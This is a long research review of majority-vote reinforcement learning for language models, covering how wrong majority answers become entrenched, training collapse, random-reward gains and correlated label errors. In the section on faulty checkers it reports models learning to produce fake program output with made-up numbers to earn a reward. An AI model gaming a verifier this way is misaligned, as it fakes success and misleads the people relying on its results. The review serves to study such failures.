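They next chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and again trained the model on each one separately. This time they tested it on two other problems that it initially got wrong. Training on the wrong answers led the model to get both right.

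The two test problems were the same two that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right when it trained on them alone, which makes this result less surprising. On both, the model's highest-scoring responses already tended to have the correct answer, so any training that made it follow its strongest preferences more closely might have been enough to make it give that answer. The experiment shows that updates from a problem the model gets wrong can fix its answer to another problem, but two problems chosen this way can't show how often that happens.

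### Thirty-two confident mistakes

In their most demanding test, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question in a large collection and selected 32 questions on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the responses. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on only those questions, using majority votes over eight responses. Every training step covered all 32 questions, and they based the setup on runs that lasted 600 steps.

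At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 majority answers were correct, presumably because a vote among only a few samples sometimes differs from the model's most probable answer. After step 100, all 32 were wrong. Agreement on the wrong answers kept growing, as expected if training makes the errors permanent.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose in the same run, although the model trained on no questions from either benchmark. He et al. suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally. In an earlier run on 32 ordinary questions, the model's average KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057 after 600 steps, and a run on 512 questions moved it about twice as far. Runs on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those on 512 or more eventually collapsed.

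A local change would explain why the wrong answers did little harm elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why other questions improved. Wilson and colleagues' account, that correct labels on some questions outweigh wrong labels on others, cannot explain the improvement either, because this run had almost no correct labels. The benefit must have come from something the model can learn even when wrong answers are rewarded, such as finishing a solution and presenting the answer in the required format.

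### Repairs on held-out questions

Wilson and colleagues counted the questions outside the training set on which the model's majority answer changed from wrong to right. They used the 134 MATH-500 problems rated level 5, the hardest level, and sampled 64 responses to each from Qwen3-4B-Base before training and after 20 steps of majority-vote training. By then the model had been trained on less than a fifth of its training questions.

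| Majority answer before training | Problems | Changed after 20 steps | Rate | Rate expected from resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 66 | 13 became right | 19.7% | 7.3% |
| Right | 68 | 3 became wrong | 4.4% | 12.7% |

Some majority answers would change by chance if the researchers drew new responses. To estimate how many, they split the trained model's 64 responses in half and counted how often one half's majority answer was right and the other's was wrong. Wrong majority answers became right at nearly three times this baseline rate, while right ones became wrong at less than the baseline rate.

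The baseline is imperfect. Votes of 32 are noisier than votes of 64, which pushes it up, but the trained model's answers vary less than the original's, which may push it down. The 95% interval for the repair rate is 10.6% to 28.8%, and its lower end is not far above the baseline. Wilson and colleagues also checked the two sets of questions for overlap and found one level-5 problem that appeared word for word in the training collection and two near matches. Removing all three barely changed the repair rate.

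Even so, 53 of the 66 wrong majorities remained. Training also improved single responses more than the vote. The share of correct single responses on these problems roughly doubled, from 18.5% to 37.4%, while the accuracy of the 64-response vote rose from 50.3% to 58.5%. Wilson and colleagues had two runs of each kind to compare after ten steps. At that point, the vote averaged 54.1% under majority-vote training and 59.0% under gold training, so majority-vote training had produced less than half the improvement that gold labels gave.

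There are also signs of entrenchment in the same run. The average majority-vote reward on the training questions exceeded the model's true accuracy by 0.09 at the start and 0.15 later, while in the gold run the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. The gap grows when wrong majority answers make up a larger share of the responses, so the model was becoming more confident in its wrong majorities, even on questions it was seeing for the first time. It corrected some wrong majorities on held-out problems but became more confident in others.

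### How far the results agree

The findings mostly agree once training questions are separated from held-out ones. In Lin and colleagues' runs and in the run on 32 confident mistakes, the model met the same questions dozens or hundreds of times, and its wrong answers almost never changed. Wilson and colleagues followed questions on which the model was never rewarded, and a fifth of the wrong majority answers changed within 20 steps. A run by He and colleagues showed both effects: the model was stuck on a wrong answer to every training question, while its scores on other benchmarks rose.

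Zuo and colleagues' results do not fit this division. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions, the share of those questions on which its majority answer was wrong fell from 33.6% to 14.8%. Training must have corrected at least 56% of the wrong majority answers, and more if it also made some right ones wrong.

He and colleagues report something similar for the same model. Before training, the majority vote over 1,024 of its responses was right 50.8% of the time. After 100 passes through the questions, a single response was right 68.1% of the time. Even if the trained model was always right on the questions that the original majority had answered correctly, it must have averaged at least 35% on the rest. He and colleagues attribute these figures to AIME 2024, but they are far above the 40.2% that Zuo and colleagues reported on that benchmark, so they may cover other benchmarks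 too.

How close the correct answer was to winning at the start probably explains part of the difference. Lin and colleagues counted only problems with fewer than 15% of responses correct, and each of the 32 questions had a wrong answer that appeared in more than 40% of responses. MATH-500 as a whole also includes questions on which the correct answer lost narrowly. But narrow losses are unlikely to explain a repair rate above one half, because in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer that started in second place won at most about a fifth of the runs when the model trained on one question at a time.

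The remaining difference must come from the influence of other questions or from something particular to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. None of these groups trained a model on a set of questions and then repeated the run with those questions held out, which would be the cleanest way to measure how much a question's own wrong label matters.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when its rewards were unrelated to correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models, which come from other developers, improved little or got worse with the same training. Most of Qwen's gain also disappeared on AIME 2025.

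Random rewards contain no information about any question's answer, so the gains from training on them can't come from correct labels helping to fix wrong ones. If majority-vote training works the same way, majority answers that change from wrong to right may show only that the model already had useful habits that almost any training would bring out.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues suggested that GRPO's clipping rule amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Others blame contamination, meaning the benchmark's questions were in the model's original training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi also describe work that finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains on models outside the Qwen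 family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) summarises further experiments in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and also rewarded models for matching majority answers that were wrong. Both rewards clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually harmed it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained further, gained only slightly. The Qwen base models scored much lower when questions were wrapped in the official chat template, so some of the gain from training may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

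*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) followed individual questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right only after training with uninformative rewards. On LiveMathBench, which the paper treats as uncontaminated, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper suggests that the model had learned to present its answers properly. It attributes the larger gains on MATH-500 to memorised material that training made easier to retrieve.

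These effects also occur outside Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out behaviour the model is already capable of, and some random updates then reinforce it. On this view, the outcome depends on what the starting model can already do, which is a lot for the Qwen maths models.

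This explanation fits some of the repairs better than others. The large repair on MATH-500 involved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and random rewards give that model nearly three-quarters of the gain from gold training on that benchmark. That repair is therefore weak evidence that correct votes on some questions fix wrong votes on others. The explanation could also easily account for the run on 32 confident mistakes, which, much like the replication, rewarded a Qwen base model almost entirely for wrong answers. He and colleagues did not repeat that run on a Llama model.

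The repairs that Wilson and colleagues report are harder to dismiss as an effect of better formatting. In their parallel gold run, the share of training responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 75% over 20 steps. If formatting were the only change, the accuracy of single responses would have risen by a factor of about 1.1, but it doubled on the level-5 problems. The advantage of gold training also suggests that the model learned something from correct labels beyond formatting. However, Wilson and colleagues did not train a model on random rewards to see how many wrong majorities it would repair.

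Models that gain little from random rewards provide another check. Wilson and colleagues collected results from several earlier studies that trained models on one set of questions and tested them on another.

| Model | Test | Before training | After majority-vote training | After gold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 52.7% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K and MATH-500 | 56.2% | 59.1% | 60.4% |
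| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 43.0% | 46.4% | 47.5% |

The gains are small, and the MATH-500 scores in the first and last rows are approximate because Wilson and colleagues read them off a graph. But majority-vote training produced most of the gain that gold training did, including on two Llama models, and random rewards do little for Llama. Habits peculiar to Qwen therefore can't fully explain the improvement on held-out questions. However, these scores measure single responses, which can improve without any majority answer changing. The direct evidence that majority-vote training corrects wrong majorities on held-out questions still comes from 13 problems and one Qwen model.

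## Whether errors on different questions reinforce one another

For systematic misconceptions, the two cases differ mainly in how errors on different questions combine. If the errors push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, but if they push it in the same direction, training could entrench a whole class of errors at once.

### Why shared errors grow faster

Suppose a model has only two parameters, so that every update can be drawn as an arrow on a map. On each question, the correct part of the training signal moves the model one unit east, and an error moves it one unit north or south.

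In the first case, a coin toss decides whether each of 100 errors moves the model one unit north (+1) or south (−1). The square of their sum contains 100 squares, each equal to 1, and 9,900 products of two different errors. The products are equally likely to be +1 or −1, so they average zero, and the square of the sum averages 100. The errors therefore leave the model about √100 = 10 units off course. If every error instead points north, all the products are +1, the square of the sum is 10,000, and the model ends up 100 units off course.

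| Questions | Distance east | Off course, coin-toss errors | Off course, 60% of errors north | Off course, all errors north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 (6°) | about 20 (11°) | 100 (45°) |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 (0.6°) | about 2,000 (11°) | 10,000 (45°) |

Errors cancel out over many questions only if they are unrelated. Suppose each question moves the model one step east, the correct direction, and one step north or south in error. If 60 of every 100 errors point north and 40 point south, the model's overall direction will be about 11 degrees off, however many questions it trains on.

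Wilson and colleagues looked for this pattern in real gradients by summing them over more and more questions from Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch. They describe the sum's growth by an exponent, which is 0.5 for square-root growth and 1 for proportional growth. The exponent for the majority-vote errors stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, while the exponent for the gold gradients rose from 0.58 in small batches to 0.87 at around 150 questions. On ordinary mathematics problems, the errors added up much like coin tosses, at least on questions where the model gave both right and wrong responses.

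### Flipping labels at random and by a rule

Wilson and colleagues also created shared errors deliberately. They took 16 responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to each of 636 questions and reversed the gold reward on a chosen share of the responses, so that some correct responses got 0 and some wrong ones got 1. They picked the responses at random in one version, and in the other they took the reward away from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. They estimated the noise-corrected cosine between the resulting update and the gold update.

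| Approximate share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips (95% interval) | Cosine, flips by length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 (0.98 to 1.03) | 0.77 (0.75 to 0.80) |
| 20% | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.06) | 0.29 (0.25 to 0.32) |
| 30% | 1.04 (too noisy for an interval) | −0.13 (−0.16 to −0.08) |

Flipping rewards at random shortens the expected update but doesn't change its direction, as long as J stays positive. J is the share of correct responses that are rewarded minus the share of wrong responses that are rewarded. With 20% of rewards flipped, J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the expected update is 60% as long. If the same share is flipped based on response length instead, the update turns by about 73 degrees. When about 30% are flipped this way, the angle exceeds 90 degrees, so a small step along the update would make correct answers less likely overall.

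The average cosine between errors on different questions was 0.042 to 0.048 under the length rule, compared with at most 0.0014 under random flips and 0.0079 for the gold gradients. The average was higher under the length rule than under random flips on all five models.

This is strong evidence that the structure of the errors can matter far more than their number. It is weaker evidence about misconceptions, because the length rule is not a false belief. A model can follow that rule by making much the same change on every question, whereas adding successive percentages is a mistake on only some questions and affects particular steps of the reasoning. Wilson and colleagues did not measure whether the errors from such a misconception share a direction in the model's parameters.

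Length is also an unusually harmful choice because it is closely tied to correctness in this model; a reward based on length alone gave a cosine of −0.42. Less contrived preferences did much less damage. When Wilson and colleagues scored the responses with an off-the-shelf reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, the errors were even more closely aligned (0.054), but the cosine with the gold update was still 0.98. Aligned errors change an update's direction only slightly if their shared part is small or points mostly along the gold direction.

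### Full training runs with shared errors

The flipping test compares updates without training a model on them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models, but with a faulty answer checker instead of a vote. The models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, learned to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and never repeated a question.

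When the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers at random, or rejected 50% of correct ones at random, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar final accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in theory for random errors with a positive J, but warns that labels written by AI models can contain systematic biases as well as random noise.

Egashira and colleagues found that systematically accepting wrong answers was much more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer within a fixed margin of the true one, nearly all wrong answers earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with a perfect checker. When it accepted every response containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake program output with made-up numbers, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

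The result closest to a misconception came from halving the accepted margin, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the true answer or only below it. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes than the two-sided one, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors systematically pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating. This resembles the map example, where errors to the north and south cancel but errors in one direction add up.

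Some shared errors faded. If a rewarded phrase was rare at the start and usually appeared in wrong responses, the model used it less as training went on. A misconception that already wins the vote is common from the start, so it would not fade for this reason. The checker also kept rewarding correct answers throughout, whereas majority voting doesn't reward them when the majority is wrong. In that respect, majority-vote training could be harsher than these experiments. But the checker's fault applied to every question, and a misconception usually doesn't.

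### Errors that add up from step to step

Errors that cancel within one batch can still accumulate over many batches. Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the update errors for each of the 36 pairs of steps from 3 to 11 in their majority-vote run. The average cosine similarity was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates.

The accumulated error grew with an exponent of 0.594. When the sign of each step's error was randomly reversed, to simulate unrelated errors of the same sizes, the exponent was 0.540. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), and the evidence for it became stronger with each added step. The errors therefore accumulate slightly faster than unrelated ones, but much more slowly than the gold signal, whose exponent was 0.762.

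Nine steps is very few, and a small cosine matters more over a longer run. If T errors have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of c, their sum is √(T(1 + (T − 1)c)) times as long as one error. With c at 0.03, the sum of nine errors is 3.3 times as long as one error, compared with 3 times if c were 0. For a thousand errors, it is 176 times as long, compared with 32.

The gold signal would still grow faster. At the steps where Wilson and colleagues measured the size of the errors, they were between 24% and 64% as long as the gold update. If both average cosines stayed the same, the accumulated error would level off at about 7% to 17% of the accumulated gold signal. That would be tolerable on average, and it might explain part of gold training's lead at the end of the run. But steps hundreds apart may be more or less alike than neighbouring ones, and the comparison again leaves out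 questions the model never answered correctly.

### Returning to the same questions

The run in that test drew new questions at every step. When a question is repeated and the same wrong answer wins again, its error will probably point in much the same direction as before. Errors that are unrelated across questions would then become correlated over time.

Suppose 20 questions have wrong majorities, and each adds an error of one unit per pass, in a direction unrelated to the others. If the errors keep their direction and size over 80 passes, each question contributes 80 units, and the 20 contributions add up to about 80 × √20, or 358. If the same 1,600 wrong labels came from 1,600 different questions with unrelated errors, they would add up to about √1,600, or 40. The example resembles Zuo and colleagues' AIME 2024 run, which started with about 19 wrong majorities and made 80 passes. It overstates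 the build-up, because a question's effect on training fades as its responses become unanimous, but by then the model consistently gives the wrong answer.

He and colleagues found that small training sets were safer than large ones, the reverse of what this reasoning suggests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. A run on 32 problems therefore went through its set 600 times, and a run on 16,384 problems just over once. The runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable. In the runs on 512 or more, the model agreed with itself more and more while its rewards became less accurate. Over three repetitions at each size, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

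The two findings concern different kinds of damage. A model trained on 32 problems can lock into wrong answers to all of them and still do well elsewhere, as happened in the run on 32 confident mistakes. He and colleagues measured the general breakdown of a model, not whether particular errors survive. Their comparison also changes two things at once, because a larger set has more distinct problems and the model trains on each one fewer times.

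### How questions can collapse together

A possible reason why larger sets collapse comes from Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. The theory starts with N yes-or-no questions. Each has a score that determines how often the model answers yes:

score of question i = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects each score. Half the questions lean towards yes and half towards no, so their pushes on v initially cancel.

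Suppose chance moves v slightly towards yes. The model then becomes more confident in its answers to yes-leaning questions and less confident in its answers to no-leaning ones. With three responses per vote, training on a question moves v most when the leading answer has a probability of about 79%. If the leading answers are below that level, the yes-leaning questions now affect v more than the no-leaning ones, so v moves further towards yes. If they are above it, greater confidence reduces a question's effect on v, and the imbalance shrinks.

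Collapse is therefore a race. Each question needs to become confident in its own answer before v drags it over to the other side. In a larger set, each question comes up less often and takes longer to become confident. The shared v doesn't slow down in this way, because every step moves it, whichever questions are in the batch. Ding derives a critical number of questions, roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F)),

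where δ is the size of the chance imbalance, F is the initial strength of a question's push and F* is that strength at its peak. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with λ at 0.1 and leading answers that started at 62%, it was about 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to 50%, because every question ended up with the same answer. The closeness to He and colleagues' threshold means little, since Ding chose λ freely.

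Ding then trained a small network to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version computed its answer in a way that cancels any change favouring the same answer on every input, and it never collapsed. When Ding restored this shared influence, collapse returned and became more frequent as the influence grew. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, forecasts made before training matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

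Hwang and colleagues observed coupling between questions in pretrained models. For sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, they used measurements taken before training to predict how sharing parameters would change how often each letter won. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.97. Questions that settled on an answer early kept pushing the others towards that same answer.

None of these experiments tracked a misconception. The comparison by He and colleagues and Ding's theory concern collapse in general, and in Ding's simulations collapse happened even though 80% of the initial majority answers were right. A shared preference for "yes" or for one letter is also simpler than a shared mistake in reasoning.

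One of Ding's results comes closer. Ding added a bonus for keeping yes and no equally common across questions, which stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. Training still entrenched a wrong rule. The network's answers followed a pattern that came from its own features and was unrelated to the task, so its accuracy still fell to chance.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with a model that has one known misconception, such as adding successive percentage changes, and train it on its majority answers to several sets of questions. The misconception would determine the majority answer to none of the questions in the first set, and to 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of them in the others. For comparison, matching sets would contain the same number of wrong majority answers, with the same shares of the vote but unrelated causes. Researchers would then test the model on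 new questions where the misconception applies and on similar questions where it doesn't.

If only each question's own vote matters, the misconception should become fixed on the training questions regardless of its share, and should have little effect on new questions. If errors reinforce one another, the misconception should become more common on new questions as its share grows, and the matching sets should show no such trend. If correct labels on other questions outweigh it, it should become rarer on new questions, at least while its share is small. Repeating each run with fresh questions throughout would separate the effect of questions sharing a misconception from the effect of training on the same questions repeatedly.

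No experiment appears to have tested whether errors on different questions reinforce one another. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used a model's own wrong answers as fixed labels and varied their share. The loss of accuracy grew steadily from 1.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8% when all were. With all labels wrong, the model received 149% more reward on average than with correct labels, which suggests that its own mistakes were easy to relearn. But those mistakes had many different causes, and replacing correct labels also removes useful signal, so the steady decline doesn't show that the errors reinforced one another.

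*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on examples of reasoning from known misconceptions, without a majority vote. As the number of examples of one misconception grew, many models adopted it along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. They also began to apply it to problems where it didn't belong, and their accuracy on those problems fell sharply. Adding correctly solved examples restored much of that accuracy for most misconceptions. Examples of one misconception can therefore reinforce one another and spread the error to other problems, and correct examples can limit that spread. In majority-vote training, the correct examples would have to come from questions where the model's majority answer is already right.

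## Which kinds of problem are most affected

Without a direct test on a known misconception, the best evidence comes from comparing existing benchmarks. These often differ in difficulty, number of possible answers and subject all at once, so the causes are hard to separate. Some results come from training runs, and others come from voting alone, which measures how often a wrong answer would earn the reward but not how training would then change the model.

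### Harder questions within one benchmark

Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by its five official difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reported gain (points) | Tokens per response before | Tokens per response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 45.4 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 43.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
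| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 40.0 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 26.2 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 16.8 | 1,751 | 985 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model knew too little to learn from the harder problems. Its scores before training complicate this explanation, because it did worse on level 1, the easiest problems, than on level 4. It also wrote its longest responses to the level 1 problems. Responses could not exceed 3,072 tokens, so many of these probably ran past the solution or never reached an answer. Part of the large gain at level 1 must therefore have come from learning to finish responses, which a wrong majority answer does little to prevent.

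The scores after training are a better guide. At level 5, 61% of responses were still wrong, about twice the share at level 1. Without training on correct labels at each level for comparison, it is hard to tell how many of these errors those labels would have fixed.

Correct labels cannot help if the model never produces the correct answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 competition problems with 16 responses per vote. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, training on correct labels would have had no correct response to reward.

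Using votes instead of gold labels therefore does the most harm on questions of middling difficulty, where the model sometimes finds the correct answer but gives a wrong one more often. On the hardest questions, training on the vote still rewards an error, but there are no correct responses for it to discourage. Lin and colleagues similarly judge from their training runs that intervention can help most when 30% to 70% of the initial responses are correct, because right and wrong answers hardly compete when accuracy starts near zero or near 100%.

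In their 2026 analysis of pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues give an example with problems that were extremely hard for the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 11.6 points on MATH-500 from TTRL. On AIME 2025, where it started at 0.8%, its majority answers were almost never right, and accuracy fell to zero while agreement within each group of responses climbed towards 100%. The model could have settled on a different wrong answer for each question or on one stock answer for all of them, so this run may not be a case of entrenched errors.

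### The same questions for stronger and weaker models

How hard a question is depends on the model. Lin and colleagues describe the damage as concentrated in weaker models on harder problems. Their degraded share on MATH-500 ranged from 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

Starting accuracy does not explain the order, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started well ahead of Qwen3-4B, yet it got worse on far more problems. Qwen3-4B finished at 89.1%, so its low initial score probably understated what it could do.

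The Llama figure also seems to depend heavily on the training set-up. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the same benchmark using their own method, and it still solved about 90% of the problems that its initial vote had solved. Their method trains the model on pairs of responses, one with the chosen answer and one without, and pulls the model back if it later abandons an answer that had been unanimous. Removing that safeguard lowered the final accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.3%, so the safeguard alone can't account for the difference.

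Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence that a model's earlier training matters, because they changed it deliberately. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Majority-vote training on mathematics then improved its accuracy on held-out mathematics and science questions, while the accuracy of the standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or fell.

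The reasoning in the 43,500 examples seems to have been essential. When the examples contained only final solutions, the model gained little from majority-vote training, even though it had been trained on the same 52 billion tokens of extra text. With the reasoning but without the extra text, it made modest gains. A type of problem can therefore be unsuitable for majority-vote training with one model and suitable with another of the same size and design.

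### Questions that a model writes for itself

Some systems also generate their own questions, which lets researchers see how the labels change as the questions change. In *R-Zero* (2025), a model called the Challenger earns a reward for writing mathematics questions that a second model, the Solver, answers inconsistently. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the majority answer becomes the label. A question enters the Solver's training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match the label.

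After each of the first three rounds, the R-Zero team took 200 questions and checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers.

| | Questions from round 1 | Questions from round 2 | Questions from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority labels | 79.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy of the Solver from round 1 | 59.0% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Accuracy of the untrained model | 48.0% | 52.5% | 44.0% |

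The team attributes the decline to harder questions, and the round-1 Solver did score lower on each new set. But the untrained model did slightly better on the second set than on the first, even though label accuracy had fallen by ten points. The Challenger may have been finding questions on which this Solver's votes often produce the wrong label, rather than questions that are hard in general. GPT-4o may also have made more mistakes on the later questions, in which case some of the labels it marked wrong were right.

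*Learning What to Practice* (2026) avoids the last problem by using answers that people had verified. In its simplest version, which had no guidance on what to practise, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. A Solver trained with a memory of its earlier mistakes labelled 72% of the same fifth-round questions correctly, so at least some of the decline came from how the simplest version's Solver had been trained.

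When questions come from an existing collection, label accuracy also falls steeply as they get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) found this for two Qwen mathematics models that labelled the questions in a single pass. The fall was gentler when the models labelled and trained in repeated rounds.

Models could still improve while their labels got worse. Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average mathematics score from 49.2% to 54.7%. But every model eventually declined, and the smaller ones declined sooner. A 0.6-billion-parameter model was at its best after one round, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and dropped sharply in the fourth. These declines happened even though R-Zero's filter discards any question on which eight or more responses agree, which kept the most concentrated errors out of the training set.

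### The number of possible answers

When a question has few possible answers, a model's errors can spread across only a few wrong ones. The table shows the effect on reward accuracy for a model that is right 30% of the time.

| Format | Share of the correct answer | Share of the leading wrong answer | Likely winner of a large vote | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 30% | 70% | Wrong | 0% |
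| Four options, half of the errors on one option | 30% | 35% | Wrong | 35% |
| Open answer, no wrong answer above 10% | 30% | 10% | Correct | 100% |

When the majority answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, every reward is wrong, because at least half of the responses are rewarded for the wrong answer and the correct ones get no reward. The lucky hits that Zuo and colleagues rely on, in which a wrong response correctly gets no reward because it differs from the wrong majority answer, can't happen when there is only one wrong answer.

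*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) calculates how much the scattering of wrong answers affects a vote when the number of mistakes stays the same. Its example is equivalent to drawing nine voting responses at random from a pool of 20, of which 8 are correct and 12 are wrong. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

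A list of options can also create agreement that would not otherwise exist. Two different calculation errors may give 12 and 15 as open answers but lead to the same choice if the nearest option is 14. Test writers often base wrong options on common mistakes. Models may also favour an option because of its position in the list. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a test of this by Ding, from a 2026 paper separate from the theory of collapse. Shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement had come from the position of the options rather than their content.

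On multiple-choice questions about videos, a model's errors can concentrate on a single wrong option. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trained models on such questions with correct answers determined by programs, then checked what the majority labels would have been. The majority label from eight responses was wrong on 56.8% of questions for a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, all eight responses agreed on the same wrong option on 21.3% of questions, which is over a third of the wrong labels. By comparison, when Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, which has open numerical answers, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses.

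The results above concern votes. The closest comparison for training comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran TTRL on MATH-500 and on the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options each. Both sets cover mathematics, but their questions differ.

| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | MMLU-Pro mathematics before | MMLU-Pro mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7% | 62.3% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
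| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5% | 70.9% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0% | 79.5% | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2% | 77.9% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3% | 57.4% | 43.5% | Collapsed |

All five models improved on the open questions, but three got worse on the multiple-choice ones. This is only limited evidence that format matters, because two of the three declines probably have a different cause. The 10.9% in the first row is close to the 10% or so that a model would score by always picking the same letter from ten options, and the Llama run also ended in general collapse. The third model's accuracy fell by 7.6 points for unknown reasons.

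Training also lasted much longer on MMLU-Pro. At 32 questions per step, 80 passes through its questions take about 3,400 steps, while 40 passes through MATH-500 take about 625. A cleaner test would train a model on the same questions with and without the answer options, but no one appears to have done this. The argument that multiple choice makes entrenchment worse therefore relies mainly on arithmetic and voting data.

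### Science questions

GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. Zuo and colleagues trained six models on it and on mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +8.1 | +40.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +27.3 | +36.7 | −1.4 |
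| Qwen2.5-7B | +15.4 | +20.0 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +16.1 | +27.4 | +4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +5.4 | +15.1 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +19.8 | +7.0 | +4.9 |

Wang and colleagues found that TTRL had equally small effects on the GPQA scores of five other models, from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.6. Accuracy on science questions therefore improves far less than accuracy on mathematics questions, but it seldom falls much.

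Subject, format and difficulty could each explain this. The starting scores don't rule out difficulty, even though all six models in the table started much lower on AIME than on GPQA, because guessing earns 25% on GPQA. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 24.9%, about what guessing earns, while Qwen3-8B started highest, at 48.1%, and also gained the most.

Voting results on the same benchmark suggest that training raised the accuracy of a single response to about what voting achieved before training. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 responses to every GPQA-Diamond question from two small models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single response was right 34.2% of the time, and a vote among the responses was right 36.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model with TTRL, the accuracy of a single response rose from 34.3% to 36.9%.

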